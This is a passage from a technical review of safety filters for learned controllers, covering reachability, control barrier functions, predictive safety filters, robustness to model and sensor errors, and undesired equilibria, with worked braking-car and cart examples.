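The gradient ∇h(x) points in the direction of h's fastest increase, so the left side is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. The condition means that a system on the boundary must not be moving out of the set. For a given controller and under some smoothness assumptions, the set is forward-invariant exactly when the condition holds. For controlled invariance, at least one available action must satisfy the condition at each boundary point.

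For the car, h is d − v²/(2a). The distance d shrinks at rate v, and braking with strength b reduces the speed at rate b, so h changes at the rate

−v + vb/a.

This rate is zero when b equals a and negative for any weaker braking, so on the boundary of the kernel the car's only safe action is to brake as hard as it can. If the designer had used h = d instead, the rate would be −v. That does not depend on braking, so no action could satisfy the condition while the car is approaching the wall.

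A more cautious designer could calculate the set assuming that the brakes deliver only 4 metres per second every second. The required distance at 20 metres per second then rises from 40 to 50 metres. On the new boundary, the filter can choose any braking between 4 and 5 and still satisfy the condition, and the guarantee still holds if the brakes are a fifth weaker than expected. Control barrier functions extend the condition from the boundary to the interior of the set.

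### Reachability on a grid

Algebra gives the kernel for a car on a straight road, but most systems need a numerical method. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes, for every state, the smallest safety margin the system will ever have if the controller does its best and disturbances such as wind do their worst. Let ℓ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest failure state, counted as negative if x is already a failure. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, give the calculation in steps:

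V(x, k) = min( ℓ(x), maxᵤ min_w V(f(x, u, w), k + 1) ).

Here u is the action, w is the disturbance and k is the time step. The calculation starts at the final step, where V equals ℓ, and works backwards. States with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, from which the worst disturbance can force a failure. With a long enough horizon, the car at 35 metres has V = −5 because its best stopping point is 5 metres past the front of the wall. If a wet road could cut its braking to 4, V would be −15.

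*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) notes that the states outside the tube form a controlled-invariant set if the horizon is infinite. A finite horizon guarantees safety only until it ends, just as two rounds of elimination guaranteed the car's safety only for a limited time.

The standard solvers store V on a grid, and each extra state variable multiplies the number of grid cells. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) shows that good engineering can make these solvers much faster. On one workstation graphics card, its solver handles a pursuit problem with four state variables and 31 grid points per variable, or about 920,000 cells, in 16 milliseconds. Earlier work typically took minutes to hours per case and then used the stored result for the whole mission. If the set is recomputed while the robot runs, the set can reflect a change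 in the wind or a new obstacle.

Raising the resolution to 51 points per variable increases the time to 0.22 seconds, and the number of grid cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables. A quadrotor model with 13 variables would need about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ cells even at the coarser resolution. Weekly and Bayen recommend other methods for more than four variables, while *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives five or six variables as the usual limit for grids when there is no real-time requirement.

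A grid also introduces errors. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) states that existing algorithms for viability kernels guarantee the right answer only as the grid spacing approaches zero, and that at any practical spacing they may classify unsafe states as safe. It proposes a method that errs on the side of caution at every grid spacing. Numerical details can also affect the result. In Weekly and Bayen's tests on the four-variable problem, their solver's default settings gave an unsafe set about 7% smaller than that of an established solver for the same equation. Most of the difference came from how the two solvers treated the edges of the grid and smoothed the solution, and it fell below 1% once these matched.

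### Polynomial certificates

A designer can avoid the grid by finding a formula whose value the system can never increase. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a weight on a spring with friction. Its displacement x₁ and velocity x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. Under the chosen controller, x₁ changes at the rate x₂, and x₂ changes at the rate −x₁ − x₂. They use the function

V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

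The rate of change of V is −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is never positive, so a system that starts with V ≤ 1 keeps V ≤ 1 forever. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse that fits inside the permitted square and covers about 69% of it. Hobbs and colleagues describe this set as conservative, because a larger forward-invariant set exists within the same limits.

The proof works because the rate of change is minus a sum of squares, and a sum of squares cannot be negative. Sum-of-squares optimisation automates this by searching for polynomial coefficients that put every required inequality into that form. It proves the result for all states at once, but it needs polynomial equations of motion, and Hobbs and colleagues rate the amount of computation it needs as moderate to high.

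Neural controllers are generally not polynomials, but researchers have extended the approach to them. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) starts from a certified region around the resting point, then solves a sequence of optimisation problems, each certifying a region at least as large as the one before.

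### Sets defined by a backup manoeuvre

A designer who already knows a good emergency manoeuvre doesn't have to write down the safe set. The filter can instead simulate the manoeuvre from the current state. It accepts the state if the simulated path violates no constraint and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as at a standstill. For the car at 45 metres, simulated full braking ends 5 metres short of the wall, so the state is in the safe set.

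Checking a state with a single simulation usually takes much less computation than computing the whole set. The check is also easy to adapt. If the road becomes wet, engineers can update the braking strength in the simulation without recomputing a stored set.

However, the size of the set depends on the emergency manoeuvre. If the manoeuvre slows the car by 2.5 metres per second every second, the required distance at 20 metres per second doubles to 80 metres. If the manoeuvre only brakes, the set also excludes states from which the car could have steered around an obstacle. Hobbs and colleagues add that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise, and that checking the path only at sampled moments can miss a violation between them.

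In *Safety on the Fly*, Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025) show that a filter doesn't need a known safe endpoint if its simulation always runs past the moment of greatest danger. For a car braking fully from 20 metres per second, this is the moment it stops, after 4 seconds. The filter must also calculate how the closest approach to the wall changes with the car's speed. They found that the obvious method, taking the closest of several simulated snapshots, gives a poor estimate of this, which jumps as the spacing of the snapshots changes. Fitting a smooth curve through the snapshots greatly reduces the error.

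### Learned sets and what verification adds

A neural network trained on sampled states can replace the grid, which makes it feasible to handle many more variables. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* mentions learned barrier functions tested on systems with up to 16 state variables, and Feng and colleagues test their method on systems with up to 80.

Training does not guarantee that the boundary is in the right place, though. Knoedler and colleagues warn that a simple training objective can produce a tiny or empty safe set. The invariance condition applies only to states that the network labels safe, so a network can satisfy it by labelling almost nothing safe.

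Errors in the other direction are more dangerous, and Feng and colleagues' experiments include an example. A simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables must fly through a gate while staying within strict speed limits. From most random starting states, failure is unavoidable because gravity soon pushes the vertical speed past its limit. The researchers compared their method with a reinforcement-learning baseline and with DeepReachMPC, an earlier neural reachability method.

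| Method | States labelled safe | States in a verified safe set | States from which the learned policy succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning baseline | 67.67% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepReachMPC | 2.06% | 0% | 0.63% |
| Feng and colleagues | 3.73% | 3.65% | 4.82% |

The baseline labelled two thirds of all states safe, but its policy failed from every state tested. A filter that used those labels would have let the quadrotor fly into states from which that policy could not keep it safe.

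Verification here means a statistical test that looks for a subset of the learned set in which at most 1% of states lead to a violation. The test allows only a one in ten billion chance that this conclusion is wrong. This is strong evidence about the average state in the subset, but a system that keeps returning to a state that leads to a violation could fail much more often than 1% of the time.

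Feng and colleagues also trained a safety function for a racing car, using a 128-by-128-pixel overhead image of the track. In 50 simulated trials on tracks held out from training, the car never crashed when the learned filter was on, but 48% of trials without it ended in a collision. On a small physical car, the unfiltered controller crashed three times in its first lap, while the filtered one completed 10 laps without a collision. These results are encouraging, but driving tests cover only the states that the car visits.

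Another option is to repair a learned set after training. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) applies reachability updates only near the parts of the boundary where the learned function fails a version of Nagumo's condition. If the updates converge, the result is the viability kernel of the original learned set. The procedure removes states the network wrongly included but can't restore safe states the network left out.

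### Proven sets for systems with neural networks

Some recent methods produce a mathematical proof for every state in the set. Ye and colleagues consider systems in which a neural network supplies part of the equations of motion. They divide the state space into boxes and keep a box only if a single action provably sends every state in it into boxes that are also kept. They split boxes that fail and test the pieces, down to a chosen minimum size. The final collection is controlled-invariant at any resolution, although it may be empty. A separate calculation identifies boxes that lie entirely outside the kernel. The boxes in neither group are undecided, so the designer can see how much a finer calculation might still add.

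Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, consider a regulator who receives a finished neural controller and may not alter it. They look for a set that is forward-invariant under that controller, so a system that starts inside it needs no filter. Existing software can prove that a neural network maps one box of states into another, but invariant sets are rarely box-shaped. Song and colleagues therefore train a second, invertible network to warp the state space until a box appears invariant. They then use the software to prove that every state in the box stays in the box after one time step. Proving this for one step is enough because the same argument applies to every later step.

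They found proven sets for all 45 controllers they tried: 20 for a pendulum, 20 for balancing a pole on a cart and 5 for a simplified aircraft with six state variables. The comparison method found none, but it was designed to adjust the controller and the set together, and the experiment kept the controller fixed.

The size of the sets is a bigger limitation than the success rate suggests. The typical pendulum set had about 73% of the volume that domain experts had asked for, but the aircraft sets had only 0.016% to 0.025% of the requested volume. An aircraft set looks reasonably wide along each of the six variables separately, but it fills only about 0.3% of the box with those dimensions. If an operator checked only that each variable was within its range, most states that passed would be outside the proven set.

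The proofs also apply to a model that moves in discrete steps, so engineers must separately bound what happens between steps and how far the real machine departs from the model. The networks were small, with at most 128 neurons. Both this method and that of Ye and colleagues need equations for how the state changes. Researchers do not have such equations for a language model's conversation with a user, even if they can learn a region of its activations that looks safe.

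### Too small or too large

If the set is too large, the filter intervenes too late. Suppose it enforces the 40-metre boundary, but the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second. The filter applies full braking at 40 metres, as designed, and the car hits the wall at about 9 metres per second. Until then, the filter's behaviour would not have revealed the mistake.

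If the set is too small, the filter blocks harmless behaviour. A designer who assumed braking of 2.5 metres per second squared would limit a car 10 metres from an obstacle to about 7 metres per second, when a car with normal brakes could safely do 10. Such errors are easier to notice, and most seem less serious than a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore penalise their network more heavily for labelling a failing state safe than for the reverse. By their count, the network labelled as unsafe about a fifth of the states from which its policy succeeded.

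But people may switch off a system that intervenes unnecessarily. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that automatically pulls F-16 fighter jets out of dives towards the ground. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch it off. To find an acceptable threshold, a 1995 study had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. Engineers used the results to define an automatic recovery as nuisance-free if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. For the car at 20 metres per second, the same rule would allow the filter to start full braking between 70 and 40 metres from the wall.

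The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The F-16 system's requirements rank doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, and pilots can select smaller safety buffers for low-level flying. For lift doors, Hobbs and colleagues suggest the opposite priority, since failing to detect a person in the doorway is much worse than reopening the doors for nobody.

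## How does a safety filter correct a learned controller's actions?

A safe set limits the state, but a filter can change only the action. A control barrier function (CBF) converts the limit on the state into a limit on the action. It is a function h like the one in Nagumo's condition, which applies only at the boundary of the safe set. A filter that uses a CBF starts restricting the action before the system reaches the boundary and tightens the restriction as h shrinks.

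### From a safe set to a limit on the action

Suppose the state x changes at the rate

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here u is the action, f(x) is the state's rate of change when the action is zero, and g(x) is the effect of each unit of action on that rate. For a drone, f includes gravity and g describes how thrust accelerates it. Equations of this form often describe robots, aircraft, cars and power electronics (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022, *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*).

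By the chain rule, h then changes at the rate L_f h + L_g h·u. The first term, L_f h = ∇h·f, is the rate at which h would change with no action. The second contains L_g h = ∇h·g, which is how much each unit of action adds to that rate. The CBF condition is

L_f h + L_g h·u ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The condition lets h shrink, but never faster than α times its current value. If h starts at h(0), it is still at least h(0)e^(−αt) after time t, so it never becomes negative. (Many papers replace αh with a more general increasing function of h.)

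When the filter runs, it knows the current state, so f, g and h are fixed and only u is unknown. The condition is then a single linear inequality in u, and the permitted actions form a half-space. Finding the nearest one to the nominal action u_nom is a QP, and the half-space formula solves it in one line:

u = u_nom + max(0, η)(L_g h)ᵀ, where η = −(L_f h + L_g h·u_nom + αh)/‖L_g h‖².

If the nominal action satisfies the condition, η is zero or negative and the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, the filter adds a correction in the direction that raises h fastest, just large enough to satisfy the condition.

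Suppose a cart's position x must not exceed 1, and the action is the cart's speed, so ẋ = u. Then f = 0, g = 1 and h = 1 − x, so L_f h = 0 and L_g h = −1. At x = 0.8 with α = 2, the condition is −u ≥ −2 × 0.2, or u ≤ 0.4. If the learned controller proposes a speed of 1, η is −(0 − 1 + 0.4)/1 = 0.6, and the filter returns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The filter would limit the speed to 0.1 with α = 0.5 and to 2 with α = 10, so in the second case the proposed speed would pass unchanged.

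The formula does not work where L_g h is zero, because the action has no immediate effect on h there. L_f h + αh must already be positive at those states. Alan and colleagues illustrate this with an upright pendulum whose angle and angular speed must stay inside an ellipse. An untilted ellipse fails this condition where the pendulum is at its largest permitted angle with zero speed. Tilting the ellipse to exclude more of the states where the pendulum is moving outwards fixes the problem. In simulation, the nominal controller alone brought the pendulum upright, but the pendulum's state left the tilted ellipse on the way. With the filter, the state stayed inside.

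### Time steps

The guarantee assumes the filter updates the action continuously, but a computer updates it at intervals and holds it constant in between. If the cart at 0.8 moves at the permitted speed of 0.4 for 0.6 seconds, it travels 0.24 and ends at 1.04, past the limit. The permitted speed falls as the cart advances, but the filter did not recompute it in time.

A step of Δt at the highest permitted speed changes the cart's margin from h to (1 − αΔt)h. The new margin is non-negative only if αΔt ≤ 1, but here αΔt is 1.2, so it becomes negative. A 0.5-second step would have brought the cart exactly to the limit, and a 0.1-second step would have brought it to 0.84.

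Designers can also build the time step into the condition. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give a discrete-time version, which in its simplest form is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − s) h(current state), with s between 0 and 1.

The number s is the largest share of the margin that one step may use. With steps of 0.6 seconds and s = 1, the cart's speed limit at 0.8 is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33, which takes the cart exactly to 1 in one step. The drawback is that if the next state depends on the action in a complicated way, the permitted actions may no longer form a half-space, or even a convex set.

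Violations can also happen between updates. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* that designers can prevent them by making the CBF condition stricter. The gap between the continuous and the sampled system is smaller when the time step is shorter and when the filter's output changes more gradually with the state.

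### When no action is permitted

The one-line formula doesn't limit the size of the action, but real actuators do. The car in the earlier example can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. Suppose its designer wrongly assumes 8 and uses h = d − v²/16, where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. At 25 metres and 20 metres per second, h is zero, and the condition requires braking of at least 8. The brakes can't deliver that, so the permitted set is empty. With the correct function, d − v²/10, full braking satisfies the condition at every state in the safe set.

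Several limits can also conflict. Each adds a half-space, and the filter projects onto the region where they all overlap, if there is one. Suppose a robot is 0.1 metres from a wall ahead, and a trolley 0.1 metres behind the robot is approaching at 0.5 metres per second. With α = 2, the wall limits the robot's forward speed to 0.2 metres per second, while the trolley requires at least 0.3, so the robot can satisfy either limit but not both. Designers sometimes merge several barrier functions into one, but Mestres and colleagues warn that this can shrink the safe set unnecessarily and still does not guarantee that a permitted action exists.

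The usual remedy is a slack variable, an amount by which the action may break the condition in exchange for a penalty. For the cart, the filter could minimise

(u − 1)² + 9s² subject to u ≤ 0.4 + s and s ≥ 0,

where s is now the slack. The answer is u = 0.46, so the filter breaks the limit slightly even though a permitted action exists. A linear penalty avoids this. If 2s replaces 9s², the answer is exactly 0.4. Schoellig and colleagues explain that in convex problems, a large enough linear penalty gives the same answer as the strict limit whenever the strict limit can be met. They note that designers often add a quadratic penalty as well to discourage large violations.

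Slack ensures that the filter always returns an action, but not that the action is safe. For the car with the wrong barrier function, a heavily penalised slack variable leads to full braking, and the car still hits the wall at about 12 metres per second. It's better to prove in advance that a permitted action within the actuator limits will always exist. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) provides a certificate of this for linear systems that start in a given region.

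### Planning a path to safety

A CBF filter needs the safe set in advance. A predictive safety filter instead searches for a safe plan at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed one for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. Each time the controller proposes an action, the filter does the following:

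1. It considers sequences of N actions, starting from the current state, and predicts where each would lead.
2. It keeps only the sequences that stay within every limit and end in a terminal set, a region from which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.
3. Among these, it finds the one whose first action is closest to the proposed action.
4. It applies that first action and repeats the process at the next step.

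As an optimisation problem, this is

minimise ‖u₀ − u_nom‖² subject to xᵢ₊₁ = F(xᵢ, uᵢ), all xᵢ and uᵢ within their limits, and x_N in the terminal set,

where x₀ is the current state and F predicts the next state.

For the car, the terminal set can be the states in which it is stopped in front of the wall. Suppose the car is moving at 20 metres per second, the controller proposes to coast, and each command lasts one second. From 60 metres away, coasting leaves 40 metres, which is just enough to stop, so the filter allows it. From 45 metres away, coasting would leave only 25 metres, so the filter replaces it with the nearest safe command, which is to brake at about 3.6 metres per second squared. After one second, the car is 26.8 metres from the wall and moving at 16.4 metres per second, and full braking can just stop it in time.

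If the model is correct and the terminal controller keeps the system in the terminal set, then once the filter has found a plan, it can find one at every later step. This property is called recursive feasibility. After the first action, the system is where the plan predicted, so the other N − 1 actions still lead to the terminal set. Adding one action from the terminal controller makes a new full-length plan, and the same argument applies at each later step.

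Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow terminal sets that the system may leave, as long as it stays within its limits afterwards. With such a set, the filter may fail to find a full-length plan. It then looks for one a step shorter, which must exist because the rest of the previous plan qualifies. If this keeps happening, the system reaches the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over.

The search can take a lot of computation. Schoellig and colleagues note that the search is a quadratic program if the dynamics are linear and the limits and terminal set have flat sides, but a nonconvex problem if the dynamics are nonlinear.

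An imperfect model also breaks the argument for recursive feasibility, because the system doesn't end up exactly where the plan predicted. The filter can compensate by using stricter limits for later steps of the plan, which leaves room for future corrections. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that this keeps the system safe with a chosen probability, if the model's errors are small enough.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. The filter allowed an action only if it could also find a plan to swing the pendulum back down to the terminal set, near the bottom, within 20 steps. The limits tightened over each plan and were about 38% stricter by the end. With the filter, the pendulum reached the top after eight attempts, or 30 seconds, without breaking the limits, whereas the same learning method broke them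 without the filter. However, they chose the amount of tightening by simulation, so the result demonstrates the method but does not prove that this pendulum is safe.

Later work relaxes some of these requirements or adds new ones. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds slack and a recovery mechanism for states from which no valid plan exists. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) uses a neural network as the model. Its proof that a plan will always exist needs further assumptions, including a terminal controller that works despite the model's errors and a cap on the predicted uncertainty at the end of the plan.

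### Using a known manoeuvre

If the designer already has an emergency manoeuvre, a backup CBF can avoid both searching for a plan and an empty permitted set. At each step, the filter simulates the manoeuvre and limits how fast the current action may shift the simulated path towards a violation. Each checked point on the path gives one linear inequality, and the filter projects the nominal action onto the actions that satisfy them all. If the manoeuvre works from the current state and the designer has chosen suitable limits on the rate, the manoeuvre's own action satisfies every inequality. That action also respects the actuator limits, so at least one action is always permitted.

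The filter has to calculate how a change in each state variable would alter the simulated path. For n state variables, this means solving n + n² differential equations at every step, or 72 for an aircraft model with eight variables. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025), a cheaper filter mixes the two available actions:

u = (1 − μ)u_nom + μu_backup.

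The filter uses the smallest μ between 0 and 1 that satisfies every inequality. A formula gives this value directly, and the method needs only 3n equations, or 24 for the aircraft.

The filter considers only actions on the line between the nominal and the backup action, so the result is not generally the nearest permitted action. The method is similar to scaling towards an interior point, with the backup action in place of the interior point. If the aircraft only needs to change its roll rate, the filter also moves its pull-up command the same fraction of the way towards the backup value.

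In a simulation, the nominal controller's commands would have taken the aircraft out of its permitted airspace. The new filter kept the aircraft inside and let it fly smoothly along the boundary. An older method, which chooses μ with a hand-tuned formula, also kept it inside but made it roll back and forth.

### Building the barrier from the set

Engineers often have a safe set but no convenient function h. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) constructs h from the set itself for linear systems with convex constraints. The method scales a convex controlled-invariant set with the origin inside it until the set's boundary passes through the current state, then defines h as 1 minus the scaling factor. If the set is the interval from −1 to 1 and the state is 0.8, the factor is 0.8 and h is 0.2.

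The filter then applies the discrete-time condition with a single setting, s. With s = 1, it intervenes only to prevent the system from leaving the safe set. With s = 0.2, it lets each step use up at most a fifth of the margin, so it intervenes earlier and more smoothly. The method can also bring the system back from just outside the safe set if the designer starts with a larger set that remains invariant under disturbances and uses a slightly shrunken copy as the safe set.

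Wabersich and colleagues simulated a chain of five pendulums with ten state variables. An approximate method computed a safe set in about a second, whereas a classical method for computing the largest such set had not finished after 24 hours. The pendulums returned to the safe set from a starting point outside it, even though the nominal actions were random.

The filter also ran on a real electric motor, which needs a new command every 150 microseconds. The filter's quadratic program was solved for all cases in advance, and the solution was stored as 127 regions, each with its own linear formula. Looking up the right formula takes at most 28.04 microseconds. The motor's state never left the safe set, so this experiment did not test recovery from outside it.

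### Closed forms for several limits

Storing or deriving a formula is useful even when a solver would be fast enough on average. Mestres and colleagues note that a solver may miss its deadline or produce numerical errors, and that aerospace engineers would have to certify it for every flight scenario.

With several constraints, the formula for the corrected action depends on which constraints are active, meaning that the action lies exactly on their boundaries. Mestres and colleagues derive a formula for each possible combination of active constraints. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of constraints, so their filter first checks whether the combination from the previous time step is still correct and calls a solver only if it isn't.

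In a simulation of three quadrotors with 54 collision constraints and 18 limits on the commands, the filter needed the solver at 112 of 2,000 steps. On average, it was 6.74 times faster than solving the QP at every step.

In *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections*, Goel (2026) starts from a different guess, that the active constraints are the ones the nominal action violates. The filter moves the action to the nearest point where all of those constraints hold with equality. This point is the true projection if and only if it also satisfies every other constraint and no multiplier is negative. These are the same multipliers that identified the nearest point for the two motors.

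For the request (3, 1), which broke both the shared budget and the first motor's own limit, the multipliers were 0.5 and 1. Neither is negative, so the guess that both limits are active is correct. A request of (1.6, 1.4) breaks the same two limits and leads to the same point, (1.5, 0.5), but the multipliers are 0.9 and −0.8, and the negative value means the first motor's limit should not be active. The true projection is (1.1, 0.9), which is 0.71 from the request, while (1.5, 0.5) is 0.91 away. Both points are admissible, so a filter that skipped the check would still be safe here, but it would change the action more than necessary.

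The same thing happened in Goel's simulation of a vehicle steering around two circular obstacles. For part of the route, the first guess gave a safe action that was not the nearest one, and the filter found the nearest one by trying other combinations of active constraints. Its answers matched a standard QP solver's to within one ten-millionth.

| Filter | System | Computing time per action | Time between actions |
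|---|---|---|---|
| Wabersich and colleagues, stored formulas | Real electric motor | At most 28.04 µs | 150 µs |
| Wabersich and colleagues, QP | Simulated chain of five pendulums | 3.4 ms on average | 100 ms |
| Goel, closed form with check | Simulated vehicle, two obstacles | 17 µs on average, at most 3.81 ms | 5 ms |
| Standard QP solver | Same simulated vehicle | 658 µs on average, at most 20.1 ms | 5 ms |

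Because the hardware and problems differ, only the last two rows are directly comparable. Goel's filter was about 39 times faster than the solver on average but only about 5 times faster in the worst case. The worst case matters more for a system with a deadline. The solver's slowest run took four times as long as the interval between actions, while the filter's slowest run finished within the interval.

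### Errors in the model and the sensors

The QP's solution is guaranteed to be safe only if the model of the system is correct, the filter knows the true state, and the filter updates the action often enough. Alan and colleagues show how the model can be wrong, using a full-size truck that follows another vehicle.

The barrier function was the gap between the vehicles minus the gap required at their current speeds. In simulation, the filter kept this value positive while the vehicle ahead braked hard, but on the real truck the same filter repeatedly let the gap become too short. The truck's acceleration lagged behind the commanded acceleration and at times differed from it by about 4 metres per second squared.

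A common way to handle such errors is input-to-state safety. It accepts that a disturbance may push the system slightly out of the safe set, and limits how far. Suppose the system receives u + d instead of u, where the error d is never larger than δ. The error can lower the rate of change of h by up to ‖L_g h‖δ. The filter therefore uses a stricter condition,

L_f h + L_g h·u ≥ −αh + ‖L_g h‖²/ε,

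where a smaller ε means more caution. In the worst case, the extra term and the disturbance together contribute ‖L_g h‖²/ε − ‖L_g h‖δ, which is never less than −εδ²/4. If ε is constant, a system that starts in the safe set therefore always keeps

h ≥ −εδ²/(4α).

Suppose the cart's actual speed can be up to 0.2 higher than the command. If the controller keeps pushing forwards, the original filter could let the cart drift to 1.1. With α = 2 and ε = 10, the stricter filter allows a speed of 0.3 instead of 0.4 at x = 0.8, and the cart can never pass 1.05.

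For the truck, Alan and colleagues set δ to 4.5 metres per second squared, slightly above the largest error they had measured. They also let ε vary with the margin, as ε = ε₀e^(λh), so that a positive λ makes the filter more cautious at close range. They tested nine combinations of ε₀ and λ three times each, and five combinations kept the required gap. The table shows some of the results. A negative value means the gap was shorter than required.

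| ε₀ | λ | Guaranteed minimum of h | Lowest h measured | Extra following distance at steady speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −202.50 m | 1.02 m | 4.69 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.01 m | 0.78 m | 4.34 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.38 m | 0.35 m | 4.70 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.80 m | −1.27 m | 2.22 m |

The guarantees poorly predict how the settings performed in the runs. The first setting kept the required gap, although its guarantee is practically meaningless, while the last broke the original limit despite having the strongest guarantee of the nine. Even the guarantee of −4.38 metres does not rule out a collision, because the required gap at a standstill is only 2 metres. The successful runs are better evidence that the correction works, but they all used the same recording of a vehicle braking hard.

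Errors can also build up over time. *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (2026) gives a limit for filters that work in discrete steps. If each prediction of h can be wrong by up to e, h can eventually fall to −e/(αΔt). With an error of 0.01 per step and αΔt = 0.2, h can fall to −0.05, because the filter only has to undo a fifth of any violation at each step. Lowering α makes the filter gentler but also weakens its protection against repeated errors.

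Sensor errors have a similar effect. If the cart's sensor always reads 0.1 too low, the filter calculates a speed limit of 0.6 instead of 0.4 at x = 0.8, and can let the cart drift to 1.1. Alan and colleagues count such errors as part of the input disturbance because they lead to the wrong command. This works if the designer can set a realistic bound on the error. If a camera fails to detect an obstacle, the filter has no constraint for that obstacle, and no choice of ε makes up for it.

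## Can projection itself make a system unstable or leave it stuck?

Even with a perfect model and perfect sensors, a filter can keep a system safe and still prevent it from ever reaching its goal. Suppose an agent on a flat floor sets its own velocity, and its controller steers it toward the origin with u = −x. On an empty floor this controller is stable, because the agent approaches the origin from every starting point. But if there is an obstacle, a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 3), an agent that starts at (0, 6) drives straight into it, so the controller is stable but unsafe.

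A filter with the barrier function h = ‖x − (0, 3)‖² − 1 keeps the agent out of the disc. At (0, 4), the top of the disc, the nominal action is (0, −4). Since h is zero there and its gradient is (0, 2), the filter permits only actions whose second component is at least zero. The nearest of these to (0, −4) is (0, 0), so the agent stops. The same calculation repeats at every later step, so the agent remains safe but never gets closer than four units to its goal.

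### When a stuck point attracts

Control theorists call such a resting point an undesired equilibrium. Here, only agents on the line directly above the disc get stuck. At the edge of the disc, the filter removes the inward part of the velocity and leaves the part that runs along the edge. At an angle φ from the top, the remaining speed is 3 sin φ, directed away from the top. An agent at (0.01, 4) therefore slides round the disc and leaves it for the origin after about 1.9 seconds. Even an agent only a millionth of a unit off centre leaves after about 5 seconds. The resting point is a saddle point, meaning that it attracts agents along one line and repels them in other directions, so a little noise is enough to free a stuck agent.

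A different controller can make the same point trap nearby agents. The nominal action (−6x₁, −x₂) still brings the agent to the origin on an empty floor, but it corrects sideways errors six times as strongly. The sideways pull now outweighs the tendency to slide off, so agents near the top of the disc move towards (0, 4). An agent that starts at (4, 8) is only 0.06 from the centre line when it comes level with the top, so it also gets stuck. Two new saddle points appear at (0.8, 3.6) and (−0.8, 3.6), where the nominal velocity points straight at the disc's centre. Agents that reach the edge between these saddle points slide to the top, while agents that reach it further round escape.

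For this disc, the top attracts agents when the sideways gain is more than 4 times the forward gain. In general, the threshold is L/r, where L is the distance from the goal to the far side of the disc and r is the disc's radius. A disc with a larger radius has a flatter edge, which traps agents more easily.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, found such traps in a related controller that has no separate nominal action. The controller uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, so making it fall steadily brings the system to the goal. At each step, a QP computes the smallest action that satisfies the CBF condition and, as far as possible, makes the Lyapunov function fall. In their simulation, an agent that started at (4, 4), well clear of a disc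 of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3), never reached the goal at the origin.

By their condition, a stuck point is a trap, meaning that it attracts nearby states, if the Lyapunov function curves more sharply there than the barrier function does, after rescaling the barrier function so that the two gradients match. Along the edge at the top of their disc, the curvature is 6 for the Lyapunov function and 3 for the rescaled barrier function, so the stuck point there is a trap.

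### Stuck points, loops and runaway paths

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, assume that the nominal controller alone would bring the system to the origin from any starting point, that the origin lies strictly inside the safe set, and that every safe state has an action that satisfies the CBF condition with some margin. Even then, adding the filter can create undesired equilibria, limit cycles (closed loops that the system repeats forever) or paths that run off to infinity.

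| Behaviour | A condition that rules it out | Effect of a larger α |
|---|---|---|
| Undesired equilibria | The safe set is {V ≤ c}, where V is a Lyapunov function of the nominal system | None |
| Limit cycles | Two state variables, finitely many separate obstacles and a large enough α | Removes them with two state variables, but not always with three |
| Unbounded paths | The safe set has a bounded boundary and α is large enough | Keeps paths from any chosen bounded region bounded |

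With this kind of filter, undesired equilibria occur only on the boundary of the safe set, at points where

nominal velocity = −c g gᵀ∇h for some c > 0.

This means the nominal velocity points exactly opposite to the direction in which the filter can push. For the disc, the nominal velocity (0, −4) is −2 times the filter's direction (0, 2). Neither α nor the choice of barrier function for a given safe set affects where these points are. The weighting in the filter's distance does, which is why Delimpaltadakis and Heemels' simulated system got stuck on the boundary under one weighting but not under another.

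Any bounded obstacle causes some failure of this kind. Agents must pass it on the left from some starting points and on the right from others. If the controller's output varies continuously with position, there must be a dividing line from which the agent does neither. Mestres and colleagues use a topological theorem to show that no such controller can keep the agent safe and also bring it to the goal from every starting point.

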